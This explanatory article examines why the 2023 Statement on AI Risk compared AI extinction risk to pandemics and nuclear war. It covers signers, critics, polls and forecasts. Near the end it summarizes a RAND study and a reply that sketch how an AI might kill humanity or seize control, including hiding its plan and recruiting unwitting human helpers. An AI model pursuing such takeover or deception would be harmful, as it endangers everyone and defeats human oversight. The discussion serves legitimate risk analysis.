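# Why the 2023 Statement on AI Risk likened AI to pandemics and nuclear war

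## What the Statement said and why its organizers chose the comparison

The Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence warning about artificial intelligence, signed by hundreds of AI researchers, company heads and public figures. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published it on 30 May 2023. Its 22 words read, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

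OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT six months before the Statement, and governments were starting to think about regulation. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that, in the month the Statement appeared, the heads of three leading AI companies met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attended, and all three signed the Statement. People who were building the most advanced AI systems had ranked a danger from their own products with pandemics and nuclear war. Readers have interpreted that ranking in quite different ways, and much of the confusion starts with the wording.

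### The wording

The signers called for mitigating the risk, which means making it smaller. They did not ask anyone to stop building AI, and they set no target for how small the risk should become. The Statement was therefore open to both people who want a worldwide ban and people who want a bigger budget for safety research.

Extinction is a much more specific word. It means the death of all humans, whereas a global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity and leaves survivors who might rebuild. Forecasters need more precise definitions. In the main forecasting study of these dangers, an event counts as a catastrophe if it kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and in some studies a fall below 5,000 people counts as extinction. COVID-19 killed well under 1% of humanity, so it was neither a catastrophe nor an extinction by these definitions. The comparison is therefore a bit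 lopsided, because it sets a single outcome of AI, the worst possible, beside two types of event that vary enormously in size. Most pandemics in history came nowhere near ending the species.

The signers did not explain how AI could kill everyone, but Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, described some ways this could happen to reporters. In an email to CBS, quoted in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023), he wrote of "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI", including the use of AI to create bioweapons. In Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*, he described a slower process in which competing AI systems run more and more of society's operations, people lose control of them, and humans "go the way of the Neanderthals".

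"Societal-scale risk" is CAIS's own term. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), its end-of-year newsletter, describes the organization's mission as reducing "societal-scale risks from AI." The term covers much more than extinction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023), CAIS sorted the risks of AI into eight categories, including personalized disinformation campaigns, AI-designed chemical weapons, and machines beyond human control. The word "other" in the Statement places extinction from AI in this class, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A danger belongs to the class if it threatens whole societies, even if it could not end humanity.

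The signers used the phrase "a global priority alongside" to claim that the three dangers deserve the same rank among the world's priorities. They gave no probability for any of them, and equal priority does not require equal probability. In an invented example, a 1% chance of an event that kills all eight billion people has an expected toll of 80 million deaths, the same as a 10% chance of an event that kills 800 million. Someone who cares only about expected deaths would rank the two equally, although one is ten times as likely. Someone who thinks that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths, because no later generations would follow, would put the less likely event first. Priority also depends on how much extra effort would help and how much effort the problem already gets.

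The claim that AI belongs on the same level as pandemics and nuclear war can be about the priority, probability or severity of these dangers, how far people can control them, or how governments should govern them. The signers of the Statement claimed that AI risk deserves the same priority as the other two.

The Center for AI Safety blurred this distinction on the day of publication. The headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War". Readers will naturally take that as a claim about the size of the risk, and it omits pandemics. The signers had agreed to the Statement's sentence, but nothing suggests that they approved the headline. Some of the press went further. The opening line of Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* presented the warning as a claim that AI is as likely to cause extinction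 as pandemics and nuclear war, which the signers had not agreed to.

### From the pause letter to a single sentence

The Statement was the second open letter on AI in about two months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a letter (the pause letter) asking AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it, as Goudarzi (2023) recalled in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Elon Musk was the best known of them.

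Most of the people who ran the leading labs did not sign the pause letter. Roose noted that few signatures came from those labs, and the Los Angeles Times found no executives of the major AI companies among the supporters. The letter was longer than the Statement and made a concrete demand, which gave them plenty to object to. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* had to explain that the pause applied only to the largest training runs, and pointed to six other governance measures in the letter. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) compares this complaint with his decision to sign the Statement, which contains no technical detail.

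CAIS credits David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, with proposing a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" the Statement. He wanted to change a field where, he testified, colleagues had for most of his career treated human extinction from AI as taboo and feared for their jobs if they raised it.

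CAIS first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Roose reported that the sentence then reached several major labs, where some employees signed it.

Hendrycks told Roose that the Statement contained no policy because CAIS had decided against "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which "dilutes the message". He wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and the remedies. He told Fortune that with longer statements "people might object to small details", and that he hoped the Statement would lead to more thought about policies. Meyer explained its appeal to the labs less charitably, saying that it made their technology look powerful and committed them to nothing. Both explanations can be true. People with very different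 motives could easily sign the Statement because it called for no specific action, so the signatures are good evidence of concern about extinction but very weak evidence of agreement on what to do.

In their accounts of the drafting, Krueger and Hendrycks explain why the text was short, but neither says who chose pandemics and nuclear war or which other dangers the drafters considered.

### Who signed

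More than 350 people had signed at launch, and TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* later put the number above 500. CAIS checked identities by email or personal contact. Besides Hinton and the three company heads, early signers included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. CAIS pointed out in its press release that Meta's leaders had not signed. Musk hadn't either, although he had backed the pause letter. A week after the launch, CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reported signers from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons.

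For the comparison, the more interesting names are those of people who work on the other dangers. The Center for AI Safety later published a longer list of signers, and specialists in all the relevant fields appear on that list:

| Field | Some of the signers |
|---|---|
| Pandemics and biology | Stephen Luby, professor of infectious diseases at Stanford; Kevin Esvelt, biologist at MIT; Leonid Chindelevitch, epidemiologist at Imperial College London |
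| Nuclear weapons and energy | Andy Weber, former US assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense; Allison Macfarlane, former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission; Angela Kane, former UN disarmament chief; Carl Robichaud, who makes grants on nuclear weapons at Longview Philanthropy |
| Climate | Alan Robock, climate scientist at Rutgers; Bill McKibben, environmental campaigner; Andrew Revkin, who works on climate communication at Columbia |

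The signatories with expertise in epidemics or arms control evidently did not think the comparison insulted their own subject. Their signatures are weaker support for the claim about AI itself, since that expertise does not make anyone an authority on what future AI systems will do. They are also a handful of people who chose to sign, so the list is not evidence of how most specialists in those fields saw the matter.

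### The reasons the organizers gave

CAIS wrote in a preamble on the signature page that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI. CAIS meant the Statement to "open up discussion" and "create common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns.

In game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose a hundred researchers privately worry about extinction, but none of them speaks because each expects the other ninety-nine to laugh. A public list of names changes what each of them knows about the rest, even if it changes nobody's mind about AI. Hendrycks described much the same situation to Roose. He called the Statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private, and said that even people in the field wrongly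 believed there were only "a handful of doomers". His launch post on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, included the hope of moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can express in public without losing their standing.

A week after the Statement, CAIS reported signs that attitudes toward AI risk were changing. The White House press secretary had laughed at the notion of extinction from AI a few months before, and now the administration's research plan called for work on "existential risk". The Statement cannot have caused that change, because the plan came out a week before it, when the subject was already becoming respectable.

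A sentence saying only that AI might cause extinction could have created the same common knowledge without mentioning pandemics or nuclear war. The explanation for the two comparisons is in the press release, where Hendrycks drew a different lesson from each.

Hendrycks used pandemics to argue for preparing early. He said that they "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that it was not too early to set up institutions so that AI risks "don't catch us off guard". He was careful to speak of the public. Epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for years, and governments had plans on paper. If anything, this strengthens his point, because the preparations fell short despite the warnings.

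He said AI researchers needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists "were having before the creation of the atomic bomb". CAIS put this next to a line from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the bomb: "We knew the world would not be the same." The example does not fit very well, because the press release says Oppenheimer called for international coordination only "later", when the weapon already existed. His case is better used to warn against waiting than to illustrate early discussion.

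Hendrycks also wanted cooperation between countries. He said the world had "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war" and that AI needed the same level of effort. In an email reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, he told Vincent that everyone recognizes a nuclear arms race as bad for the world and should see an AI arms race in the same way. He told Fox News he hoped AI could now "be addressed like those other global priorities", and he mentioned international agreements and regulation. This is the closest he came to explaining the word "alongside". He was describing how governments should treat the risk, and he gave no estimate of how likely it was.

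People were already comparing AI to nuclear technology when the Statement came out. A week earlier, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had proposed an international body for AI safety modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works to keep nuclear material out of weapons.

CAIS and Hendrycks put four aims in writing: open discussion, preparation before a disaster, early talks among scientists, and cooperation between states. It seems likely that the drafters also wanted dangers that everyone already takes seriously, so that one short sentence could convey how grave the matter was without arguing about mechanisms. They may also have liked that treaties and agencies already existed for both dangers. These are reasonable guesses, but Hendrycks did not give either as a reason for the choice.

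### Why climate change is missing

Climate change seems an obvious third example, since it threatens whole societies and governments already treat it as a global priority. CAIS did not explain why the Statement left it out, either on the signature page, in the press release or in the newsletter that followed, and no explanation by an organizer has turned up elsewhere.

The explanations in circulation for leaving out climate change come from readers who discussed the launch online. Some argued that AI is more like nuclear and biological dangers because fewer actors are involved and the harm could come suddenly, while climate change builds up over decades and involves everyone's daily life. This argument fits nuclear war, which a few governments control, better than natural pandemics, which nobody starts on purpose. Others thought that mentioning climate change would have split the audience,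 at least in the United States, because the left might have felt that the comparison belittled the climate crisis and the right might have grouped AI with causes it already distrusted. This is also plausible, although Americans were divided about pandemics too by 2023. Another suggestion was that climate change is unlikely to kill everyone, but that test, applied strictly, would also cast doubt on the choice of pandemics and nuclear war.

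The omission of climate change probably does not reflect any dislike of the analogy. In the newsletter a week later, CAIS used climate change to explain the race between AI companies. Both are collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each party has a reason to press ahead. CAIS also listed climate scientists among its supporters from the first day. The words "such as" introduce examples, so the drafters did not exclude climate change from the class of societal-scale risks.

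Some readers still called it the Statement's biggest mistake. McKibben, who has campaigned on climate for decades, signed anyway. When Meyer asked him whether AI might distract from the climate emergency, he said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and still hoped "that we might actually address one of these challenges in timely fashion".

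## How signers, critics and the public understood the comparison

Other signers understood the comparison quite differently from McKibben, and one of the best known did not believe that AI threatened human extinction.

### What the signers had in mind

The security expert Bruce Schneier had second thoughts within two days. On 1 June 2023 he wrote on his blog, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he had signed the Statement but did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had been thinking of his recent talk about humanity becoming too powerful for its systems of governance. He saw pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI as examples of that problem, so he put them "in the same bucket". He also thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". To him the comparison meant that AI was worth taking seriously, "but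 not something to panic over". The headlines about extinction surprised him, and he conceded that he should have paid attention to that word instead of the comparisons.

Schneier agreed that AI deserves as much effort as pandemics and nuclear war, but he rejected the claim that it poses a risk of extinction. A signature therefore does not necessarily show that the signer believed in that risk. Nobody seems to have asked the other signers how many of them read the statement as Schneier did.

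Krueger, who initiated the Statement, has since told the Canadian committee that AI should be "the number one foreign policy priority of every nation". In a written answer to a study of how people can adapt to AI, Krueger (2026) called extinction risk "an overriding priority" and asked for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Ranking AI first is a much stronger claim than the one he asked others to sign, which placed AI risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He was already worried about extinction when he entered the field, so he probably chose the milder wording of 2023 to win signatures.

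He argues that AI should rank first because all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. That is equally true of extinction by a virus or a nuclear war, so this argument alone doesn't justify putting AI first. The ranking depends on his view that extinction from AI "could be more likely than not", a far higher probability than most AI researchers give.

Altman and Krueger signed the same statement but drew nearly opposite conclusions about what to do. Krueger thinks only a ban would bring the risk down to an acceptable level. According to The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023), Altman told Congress that it was better to give many people access to AI early, so that society could learn about the risks before the technology became too powerful to control. On this view, a company can treat reducing the risk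 of extinction as a global priority and keep releasing products.

Another signer valued the list of names at least as much as the comparison. This person gives talks to charities, business leaders and officials, and wrote on LessWrong that nearly all of them include a slide with the statement and some of its signatories. This use is close to CAIS's aim of making the subject respectable.

### Objections to the comparison

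On the day of the launch, the philosopher Seth Lazar published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) with Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who work on AI and its effects on society. The three objected that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They pointed out that the world was still in a pandemic and that Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war "an imminent threat". They thought runaway AI would require a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate, and suspected that most of the signers agreed, as Schneier did. They wrote that company heads who really believed their current or next systems might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

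Two days later, a technologist spending a sabbatical on AI risk published a reply arguing that societies can recover from inequality or concentrated power, but not from extinction. This shows that extinction would be worse, but its priority also depends on how likely it is, because a terrible outcome with a negligible chance of happening would not deserve much money or attention.

The reply is more convincing on urgency. How soon people need to start on a problem depends on both when the danger will arrive and how long the solution will take. Hassabis expected human-level AI within a decade and Hinton within 20 years, and making it safe could easily take that long. Hendrycks had drawn the same lesson from pandemics, and Schneier was also thinking of future pandemics when he made the comparison. On the data centres, the writer answered that a company that stopped alone would lose its place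 to a less careful rival, so governments have to impose rules on all the companies at once.

Lazar and colleagues made two further points that the comparison does little to address. They thought the phrase "risk from AI" suggests a machine acting on its own, although a reckless or malicious person using AI could do the same harm much sooner. Hendrycks would probably have agreed, since he had named AI-made bioweapons as one of the pathways, but the statement doesn't mention this. Lazar and colleagues also asked why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it will not do the hard work of addressing the harms of present AI. People who fear extinction have as much reason to ask this as anyone else.

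Tim Wu, a former White House adviser on technology, worried that the nuclear comparison draws attention away from AI's present harms. In an interview quoted by The Spokesman-Review, he said that AI was clearly doing damage, but that the harms were not "yet shown to be like nuclear technology". Wu spoke the week before the Statement came out, so he was responding to earlier nuclear analogies.

Wu was right about the evidence. Everyone knows what a nuclear bomb does to a city, whereas extinction from AI was a prediction in 2023 and still is. But the signers were comparing how much priority the risks deserve, and anyone who waits for proof of an extinction risk will act too late. Wu's complaint applies better to headlines such as The Spokesman-Review's own "on par with nukes".

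Andrew Ng, who has taught machine learning to a great many students, could not see how AI would cause extinction. A week after the statement's launch, he wrote in *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023) that he saw AI as a huge benefit to society, through better healthcare, safer cars and cheaper food. He has also argued that AI would help people deal with pandemics and other large dangers.

If that is right, AI is a remedy for one of the two risks the Statement lists beside it, and slowing it down could lead to more deaths. However, the same knowledge of biology can help people design both vaccines and pathogens, so AI may well reduce the danger of natural pandemics while adding to the danger of engineered ones. Ng's argument is also stronger against the pause letter than against the Statement, whose signers did not ask anyone to slow down. Because he respected Hinton and Bengio, Ng planned to talk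 to people who took the risk seriously and report what he learned.

Ng also repeated a suspicion about motives. He wrote that regulators who spend their time on stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons have less time for rules on privacy, transparency and competition, which would be less convenient for technology companies. Lazar and colleagues argued more bluntly that the industry leaders who signed were the people best placed to gain power from AI, and that the regulations those leaders proposed would cement that power. Other skeptics told reporters that companies profit when the public believes their products are more powerful than they are.

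The usual reply is that a large share of the signers were academics with nothing to sell. Hinton had given up a job at Google, and he, Bengio and Russell were questioning work they had spent their careers on. The Spokesman-Review counted 38 people from Google DeepMind, about a tenth of the signers at launch. It also noted that the two most powerful executives in the field, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, had not signed, which would be odd if the warning were simply good for business.

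Company heads can sincerely believe the warning and also benefit from it. Their signatures deserve little weight, but the other signers include several of the people who know the technology best, so the executives' self-interest is not enough reason to dismiss the warning. It is a better reason to be careful about the regulations these companies propose.

Some people who fear AI more than Ng or Wu does make the opposite complaint, that the comparison makes AI sound too mild. One commenter on Hendrycks's launch post on LessWrong wrote that nuclear war does not belong next to AI because it cannot cause extinction. The same person thought engineered pandemics might one day be able to, but were less urgent. However, Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reported on a study in *The Lancet* that named both as extinction threats this century.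 Even if nuclear war would leave survivors, the objection does not refute the Statement, because its signers claimed only equal priority.

### What the public agreed to

Pollsters soon presented the statement to people who had not volunteered to sign it. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, did so within days. The polling firm YouGov followed in July 2023 with a poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, which announced the result in *Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI*. Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) presented the statement to students in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*. Kestin and Soares (2026) presented it to the audience of a Harvard book talk before and after the event, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

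| Pollster | Date | Who answered | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | 59% |
| AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | 70% |
| Hirabayashi and colleagues | April 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | about 40% |
| Kestin and Soares | 11 March 2026 | 89 people at a book talk | 93% before, 96% after |

The two national polls are the useful ones for judging public opinion, and both found that a clear majority agreed with the statement. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral.

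The Harvard students were much less likely to agree with the statement. This partly fits Rethink Priorities' finding that Americans aged 18 to 24 disagreed most, although it estimated that most of them still agreed. Harvard students who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree. When Hirabayashi and colleagues asked students to describe their biggest concerns in their own words, 44 answers were about job loss and only nine were about extinction.

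The figures from the book talk are very high because the audience was not typical of the public. They had chosen to hear Nate Soares, who helped write the study and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended, and half of them completed both surveys. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%, so the event did strengthen opinions. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and add that people who have just heard such a talk may feel some pressure to agree.

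None of these results shows that people rank AI level with pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence presents the other two as already important, so respondents judged only whether AI should join them as "a global priority". Someone who would spend ten times as much on preventing nuclear war as on reducing AI risk could consistently agree. Respondents also didn't have to take money or attention away from anything else. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agree may not support the specific policies needed to make AI a comparable priority in practice. Hirabayashi and colleagues summarized their result as support for treating AI "with the same urgency" as the other two, but the sentence they showed students does not mention urgency.

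AI ranks low when pollsters ask people to choose between the dangers. In April 2023, seven weeks before its poll on the Statement, Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war got 42%, a pandemic 8% and AI 4%.

In August 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,128 US citizens for *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and let them pick up to three likely causes of extinction. Fifty-five percent chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 16% AI, which also ranked behind asteroids. AI Impacts, a research group, reviewed the US polls and found that most people agree with the Statement but, as in YouGov's survey, worry more about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics when a poll lists them alongside AI.

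These rankings show that most Americans did not see the three causes as equally likely. They don't refute the signers, because they measure how likely people think each cause is, not how much effort it deserves.

Public concern about AI has grown since 2023, but mostly in polls that ask about AI alone rather than comparing it with pandemics or nuclear war. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival. Such figures are hard to interpret because people who think extinction is very unlikely may still say they are concerned, given how dreadful it would be. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern had grown among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61%, but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

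AI ranked near the top of a long list of Americans' fears in October 2026, for reasons that have little to do with extinction. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that in Chapman University's yearly survey, harm from AI to the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and US involvement in another world war, and harm from AI to the economy came seventh. *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (Marketplace, 2026) noted that both ranked above climate change.

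Voters who believe AI is dangerous do not necessarily make it a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

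## Whether the three risks are equally probable and severe

When pollsters asked Americans what was most likely to end humanity, far more chose nuclear war than AI. In the main study of the views of specialists and experienced forecasters, the order of the three risks depends on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and related subjects. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events a few months or years ahead. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and revised them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reported that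 four months of argument hardly changed either group's opinion.

The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts, and a correct prediction of extinction could never be rewarded, so they also asked participants to guess what the other experts and superforecasters would answer and rewarded the closest guesses. This encourages people to think hard, but it rewards knowledge of the other participants as much as knowledge of the risks themselves. The organizers also gave prizes for well-argued written reasons. The best guessers tended to give lower estimates of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts with each other, which may be why they scored well.

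The organizers kept the worst biological scenarios out of the main tournament because they feared that detailed discussion might give someone dangerous ideas. Participants answered questions about those scenarios in separate surveys, without giving reasons.

The table gives each group's median forecast of the probability of a catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead) and of extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2100. The nuclear figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* The biological figures are from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, with the forecasts for natural and engineered pathogens added together.

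| Danger | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Pathogens | 1.8% | 3.85% | 0.012% | 1.01% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast is crude, but it suggests that they expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones.

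The participants' written arguments help explain the difference. A nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody is likely to aim a missile at the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. Some participants thought people in remote places would also survive an AI catastrophe, because an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them. Others replied that an AI pursuing its own goals might use up resources everyone needs, or make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

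The specialists put AI first on both measures. Their estimates are harder to interpret because each group judged its own subject and the groups were small, with about 30 people for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and seven for pathogens. People who choose to study a danger may be the ones who find it most alarming. The organizers also recruited partly through groups that work on extinction risks. According to a reader who quoted the full report in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

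Estimates of small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute surveyed the public, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower if the question asked for odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this, which is plausible, but the organizers had not tested it on them.

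### Expected deaths and priorities

The superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. With a world population of 8 billion, that is at least 32 million expected deaths. They gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI, which is about 30 million expected deaths, nearly as many even though they considered the nuclear catastrophe about ten times as likely. The AI specialists gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI, which is 240 million expected deaths.

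This calculation assumes that every nuclear catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity, the minimum that counts as a catastrophe. If such wars killed 2 billion people on average, the expected toll would be 80 million. The calculation also ignores future generations and AI disasters short of extinction. Including those disasters would add at least 14 million deaths to the superforecasters' figure for AI. For anyone who puts future generations first, the extinction columns matter most, and there both superforecasters and specialists give AI a probability about five times as high as nuclear weapons.

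The organizers also asked about priorities, which is closer to what the signers of the Statement had in mind. Participants divided an extra $10,000 among the dangers, as well as the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was spending anything on them yet. Experts gave AI the largest share every time. Superforecasters did too, except in their final answer on the $50 billion, where they put nuclear risk first and AI second.

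The forecasters' answers on where extra money should go support the Statement better than their probabilities do. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI well under 1% and still wanted the next dollar to go to reducing that risk, presumably because so little money was going to it in 2022. Those answers may have changed since, as they depend on how much money each field already has.

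### How the forecasts have aged

The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out, so its forecasts predate the recent surge in AI. By September 2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. An AI system reached that level in July 2025. Across that question and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

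The check doesn't show that the experts are also right about extinction, because someone can be right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether it will kill people. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and bioweapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a typical participant did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the long-run risks.

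The surprise is still relevant, though. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming that AI would be able to replace all human labour by 2070. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. By the participants' reasoning, anyone who now expects such AI sooner than they did in 2022 should also expect a higher risk.

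The nuclear forecasts aren't very stable either. Tetlock and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters had given a 1.83% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050, defined as one that killed about 80 times as many people. The smaller disaster should be more likely, and the five-year difference in deadlines hardly explains why it got the lower forecast. The two panels were different, and a gap of one or two percentage points between such forecasts probably means very little.

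### Other estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pathogens, 0.1% from nuclear war and 0.01% from natural pandemics. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors. On these figures, AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe, and anyone who accepts them should find the Statement too modest. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the nuclear risk had risen since the book and that some developments in AI and biology had raised the risk while others had lowered it, but he did not give new percentages.

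AI researchers as a group are also more worried than the superforecasters. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, and the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The tournament's AI experts gave a similar estimate, so their concern probably was not just a result of how the organizers recruited them. But the survey also shows that these estimates are rough. A separate group of respondents gave a median of 10% for the same outcome arising specifically from humans' inability to control AI, which cannot be more likely than AI causing that outcome in any way.

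More discussion does not seem to bring the two sides closer to agreement. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, was skeptical of such forecasts. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to examine whether an AI could kill every human if it tried. Vermeer explained their 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tested this on three possible routes to extinction.

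The first was nuclear war. Vermeer's team supposed that an AI gained control of all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Even if the AI chose targets that would burn well, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The team concluded that some people would probably survive.

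The team found pathogens more worrying. A single pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave 800,000 people, far more than the few thousand who could eventually rebuild the population. But the team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100%, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. The AI would then have to deal with any communities that had isolated themselves.

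The third route was deliberately heating the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move toward the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for centuries. If an AI could get a few hundred million tonnes of them made without anyone noticing, nowhere on Earth would be fit to live. That amount is less than the mass of plastic people make each year.

Vermeer stressed how difficult this would be. The AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding its plan, and keep itself running after society collapsed. He still thought it plausible that someone could build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. His tone is reassuring, but only one of the three routes to extinction, nuclear war, failed the test.

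The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objected that an AI much more intelligent than people need not keep to the three routes RAND's researchers had considered. It also argued that an AI could take control without killing many people, citing the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender. Once in control, the Observatory argued, the AI could cause extinction by any means, over any length of time.

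The point about control is a good one, because RAND looked for plans that would kill everyone, which is a very high bar, when an AI might only need to make resistance hopeless. The Rotterdam example is less convincing, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, and the example leaves open how an AI would get the equivalent. The argument about unknown routes is a fair reason not to treat RAND's three routes as a complete list, but it is hard to use because it would apply to any such study, however thorough. One commenter on the reply reasonably asked for a concrete example of a fourth route.

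### AI as a cause of pandemics and war

RAND considered nuclear war and a pandemic as two of the routes by which AI could cause human extinction. Participants in the tournament also listed nuclear weapons and bioweapons among the ways AI could end humanity. The three risks in the Statement therefore overlap, and adding their probabilities would count some disasters twice. For example, if a terrorist used a chatbot to design a virus that killed a billion people, the disaster would be both an AI catastrophe and a pandemic.

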